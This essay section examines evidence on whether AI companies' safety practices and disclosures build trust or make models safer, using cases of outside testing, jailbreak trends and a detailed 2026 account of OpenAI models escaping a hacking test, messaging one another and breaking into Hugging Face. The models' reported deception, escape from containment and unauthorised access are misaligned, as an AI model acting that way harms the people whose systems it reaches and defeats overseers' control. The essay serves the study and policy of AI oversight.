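Admitting a problem could also make a company seem more honest but less competent, and some measures of trust would miss this because they combine different judgments into one score. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) describes an American survey that averages answers to three questions: how far people trust AI companies, whether the makers of language models put safety over profits, and whether an AI's creators can control it. The survey scores "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7.

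Suppose someone rates her general trust at 4 and also answers 4 to the other two questions because she is unsure, so her average is 4. She then reads a company's admission that its models are getting harder to monitor. She decides that the company puts safety first (7) but can't control its models (1). Her average is still (4 + 7 + 1) / 3 = 4, although she has changed her mind about both of those questions.

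In theory, a company should gain nothing by withholding its safety results. Suppose three companies run the same safety test and score 80, 50 and 20 out of 100. If none publishes, readers might assume that each scored the average, 50. The best company gains by publishing its 80. Readers then assume that the other two average 35, so the company with 50 gains by publishing as well. Only the company with 20 stays silent, and readers can infer that it scored worst. Economists call this process unravelling.

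Readers can draw a conclusion from a missing test result only if they know that the company ran the test and could have published the result. With AI companies, readers often know neither. If only one company reports that its model sometimes hides its reasoning, they can't tell whether its rivals' models do this less, do it more, or were never tested for it. The company that reported the problem may then look worse than a rival whose model is more dangerous. If every company had to run and publish the same few tests, readers would at least notice when a result was missing.

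## Whether the practices have made AI systems safer

A company can earn or lose trust regardless of whether its safety practices work. To show that a practice has made AI systems safer, researchers need an outcome measured by someone other than the company and a good estimate of what would have happened without the practice. Very little of the evidence about AI companies includes both.

### What would count as evidence

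Suppose a company publishes a safety framework in January. A government institute finds that an expert needs one hour to get dangerous biological advice out of the company's January model and six hours to get it out of the December model. The company didn't take the measurements, so the improvement is probably real. But if a similar company without a framework went from one hour to five, most of the first company's improvement would probably have happened without the framework. The framework might explain the extra hour, but so might some other difference between the companies.

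The scores for the White House commitments don't meet this standard, because they were based on what companies published about themselves and covered only companies that signed.

Improvement in models over time doesn't show that the practices made them safer, because training methods improve everywhere and some safety scores rise with general ability. A newer model can also be harder to misuse and still be more dangerous, if someone who did manage to misuse it could do much more damage.

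Evidence that a safeguard works does not show that a public commitment caused the company to adopt it. A company might have a filter that blocks nearly every dangerous request but would have built it without any framework. Shen and colleagues cite research on 18 transparency policies, which found that public disclosures were often ineffective or even counterproductive. A study of AI commitments would therefore have to measure changes in what developers do, not only what they disclose.

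### Fixes that followed outside tests

The most direct evidence comes from cases in which outsiders found a problem and the company fixed it. Anthropic described one in its system card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Apollo Research had tested an early version of the model and found that it deceived people so readily that Apollo advised against releasing it, even inside the company. Anthropic wrote that it had largely fixed the problem before release.

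However, Anthropic's own testers had seen similar behaviour, and the company traced part of the problem to training data it had left out by mistake. It would probably have fixed this without Apollo's warning, although the warning may have made the problem harder to play down.

The case for government testing is somewhat stronger. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that the British and American institutes had tested several versions of the filters for Opus 4 and its successor before release. The testers found ways round the filters. Anthropic had apparently missed one that was serious enough to make it redesign part of the system instead of just blocking that attack.

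OpenAI gave a similar account that month. The American institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a computer on someone's behalf. An attacker who combined them could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI wrote that it fixed the flaws within one business day, and the institute described the work in similar terms. But people were already using the product when the institute found the flaws, so the test reduced how long users were exposed but didn't prevent the exposure.

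Some outside reviews improve a company's evidence without changing the model. *Updates* (2026) lists METR's recommendations for OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, and OpenAI's follow-up. Better experiments can change a release decision, but only if the results are unfavorable.

Judging by these cases, outside testing has probably removed some flaws. The cases can't establish how much safer the models became, because nobody knows how many flaws the testers missed. If a model had ten serious flaws and testers found four, an attacker would need only one of the other six. Companies also have more reason to publicise a flaw they fixed than one they left alone.

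### Whether safeguards are getting stronger

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested the safeguards of many models, which makes it one of the few independent sources on how those safeguards have changed. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts looked for a universal jailbreak (one that works on many different requests) for biological misuse. Finding one took about ten minutes in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. The institute still broke the safeguards of every system it tested, and their strength varied widely between models and kinds of request.

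This evidence meets half of the standard, since the companies didn't do the measuring. The timing also fits the idea that frameworks helped. In mid-2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic began treating some models as having passed the biological thresholds in their frameworks, which obliged them to add safeguards. But two models are a tiny sample, and the companies could have adopted both the thresholds and the filters because they were worried about biological weapons.

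Comparing companies with and without a framework is difficult. In September 2025, the American institute tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had not published a framework, against models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

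The gap is very large, but frameworks are only one of many possible reasons for it. DeepSeek also had less money and fewer safety staff, and answered to a different government. The institute is part of the Commerce Department, which was promoting American AI at the time, so a comparison by an evaluator with less stake in the result would be stronger evidence.

Comparing a company's protections across different risks would avoid some of these problems. Most frameworks set thresholds for biological weapons, but some leave out other risks, as Anthropic's does with cyberattacks. If frameworks strengthen safeguards, a company's protections should improve faster against the risks its framework covers than against the others. The institutes may already hold much of the data needed to check this.

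### The Hugging Face breach

The most serious known failure happened at a company that had nearly all the practices. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) judged the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew OpenAI's models were responsible.

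According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company never meant to release did most of the damage. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was releasing at the time, also took part.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent leaving messages for other agents and getting online without permission |
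| 26 June | METR publishes a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident, then makes repairs and resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents get online again |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring raises an alert |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

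Two of OpenAI's published commitments came close to covering the test. Its *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards before release for models at the High level, but required them during development only for models at the Critical level. OpenAI placed no model at Critical until Astra in September, so the development requirement did not apply to any model in July.

The research model arguably belonged at Critical, because it had found and exploited unknown flaws without human guidance. But OpenAI was running the test partly to learn how capable its models were and what safeguards they needed. The framework therefore made safeguards depend on the result of a test that was dangerous to run without them.

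The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, only "in some cases", models it uses internally. Those cases involve risks from models getting round oversight, which arguably describes what happened. But the framework mainly addresses disasters, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the breach was far less serious.

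One promise in that document clearly did apply. OpenAI wrote that it had a plan to detect safety incidents, judge their severity and pass them on to the right teams. Yet the staff who handled the July security incident did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI later acknowledged that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the breach.

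Earlier testing had mostly not covered the research model or the environment that was supposed to contain it. METR, for example, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol only as a product.

OpenAI says it had tested the environment itself. In a letter that August, the attorneys general of Iowa and other states complained that the company had failed to confirm that the environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Both could be true, since the models exploited flaws that nobody had known about. But OpenAI's staff had seen an agent get online in May, which makes the company's claim less reassuring.

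The test also gave the models a reason to cheat. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the breach. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. A better-designed test might have prevented much of the trouble without any new safeguard.

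OpenAI's investigation nonetheless offers some of the best evidence that its safeguards work. The test ran without the instructions and controls that surround OpenAI's released products, and without the monitors that read models' reasoning. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's setup in the same kind of test could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also estimated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face's systems.

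The hundredfold figure comes from an actual comparison with and without the safeguards, but OpenAI did the measuring. The estimate about the monitors is weaker because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the breach to improve them, so they should be good at spotting that incident. If the figures are even roughly right, OpenAI already had protections that would have helped, but its promise to use them covered only customers' use of the model.

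### What changed afterwards

OpenAI now requires its monitors to run on all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, also argues that developers should have to document a run's safety before continuing it.

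The escape on 20 September tested the new arrangements. This time monitors caught the model, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), and the pause that followed lasted until 1 October. In July, the alert had come eleven days after the agents got back online. OpenAI seems to have become better at noticing an escape, although it still hadn't prevented one.

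By November, OpenAI reported that it could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In October, METR and Redwood Research had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, so the monitoring was useful but far from complete.

The framework deserves little credit for changes that followed an accident, but OpenAI's voluntary disclosure may deserve more. Platformer noted that OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail or let outside researchers investigate. Other companies can now look for the same problems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed cases in which their own models reached real organisations during tests.

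The law would not have produced this information. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that California requires reports only of incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Even those reports go to the state, not the public. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in Fortune (2026) that companies' internal use of AI should not be invisible to outsiders, and pointed to other industries' incident reporting rules.

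In mid-November, California sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public and of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state alleges more than 80 escapes, according to Katz's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (2026). Focal News, a local outlet, reports a further allegation that OpenAI disclosed only 28 of them. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

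If the allegation is right, OpenAI's published incidents left out about two-thirds of the total. Even complete counts can mislead. For example, a company with 80 escapes in ten million test runs has 8 per million, while one with 5 escapes in 100,000 runs has 50 per million. The second company has fewer escapes, but its escape rate is about six times higher. Researchers would need the number of both escapes and runs, and companies seldom publish either.

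### Moonshot's filtered training data

A company can also make a model safer without making much of a public commitment. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous model's 33%.

The filtered model scored 81% on the test instead of 90.5%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had over the previous model. Some customers would have paid for that ability, since security staff use the same skills to find flaws in their own systems. The safety benefit is less obvious, because the filtered model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

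Filtering dangerous material out of training data suits a model like Kimi, whose weights Moonshot published in November. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its training to refuse, but can't easily teach it knowledge it never had. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models with and without text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood a good deal of retraining on the missing material, though they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. A hacking agent that can search the web might get around the filter similarly, by looking up what was left out of its training.

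Outsiders can now check the 81% figure by testing the published model. To check the 90.5% figure, they would need Moonshot to release the unfiltered version too, which would defeat the purpose of the filtering.

There is little sign that a public commitment influenced this decision. Moonshot was not among the twenty companies that had signed the Seoul pledge or the twelve whose frameworks METR compared in December 2025. It may have worried about Chinese regulators, foreign customers or its own responsibility for an attack. Expectations that other companies' frameworks helped create could also have influenced it, but no public evidence establishes that. The example supports the view that companies sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but it gives little reason to think that they do so because of a pledge.

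### Studies that could settle the question

Staggering the audits would offer a good opportunity to test whether they make AI systems safer. The six companies in the September accord could draw lots, with three starting their audits a year before the others. An institute would test every company's safeguards at the beginning and end of that year, with the same number of experts and hours each time. Drawing lots would prevent the companies keenest on audits from choosing to go first.

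Six companies is a small sample, however. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so even if all three audited companies improved more than all the others, luck alone would produce that result one time in 20. Companies might also copy what their competitors learned from an audit, which would make the audits look less useful than they were. Researchers could learn more by tracking many systems within each company, such as its filters for different subjects.

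The depth of outside access is easier to randomise, because it can vary within a single company. Suppose a company has 40 systems for monitoring its AI agents. Evaluators could randomly choose 20 to test remotely and get employee-like access to the other 20. Charnock and colleagues list visits ranging from scheduled reviews to unannounced ones, and a study could randomise those too.

The company could plant ten harmless faults in each set of systems, so that what each group found could be compared with a known total. If remote testers found three and embedded evaluators found seven, the value of the extra access would be fairly clear. Finding a flaw improves safety only if the company fixes it, so a separate team would have to return some months later to check for fixes.

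Legal deadlines could help researchers where companies won't agree to an experiment. Illinois will require yearly audits from 1 January 2028, but only of developers with revenue above $500 million. Researchers could compare how safeguards change at companies above and below that threshold. Larger companies differ from smaller ones in many ways, so the comparison would work best among companies near the threshold, and there may not be many.

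Companies will probably also start preparing before the deadline, so a study that began on that date would miss part of the effect. To measure the effect of the audits, an institute would need to start testing both groups early in 2027, before most of the companies have hired an auditor.
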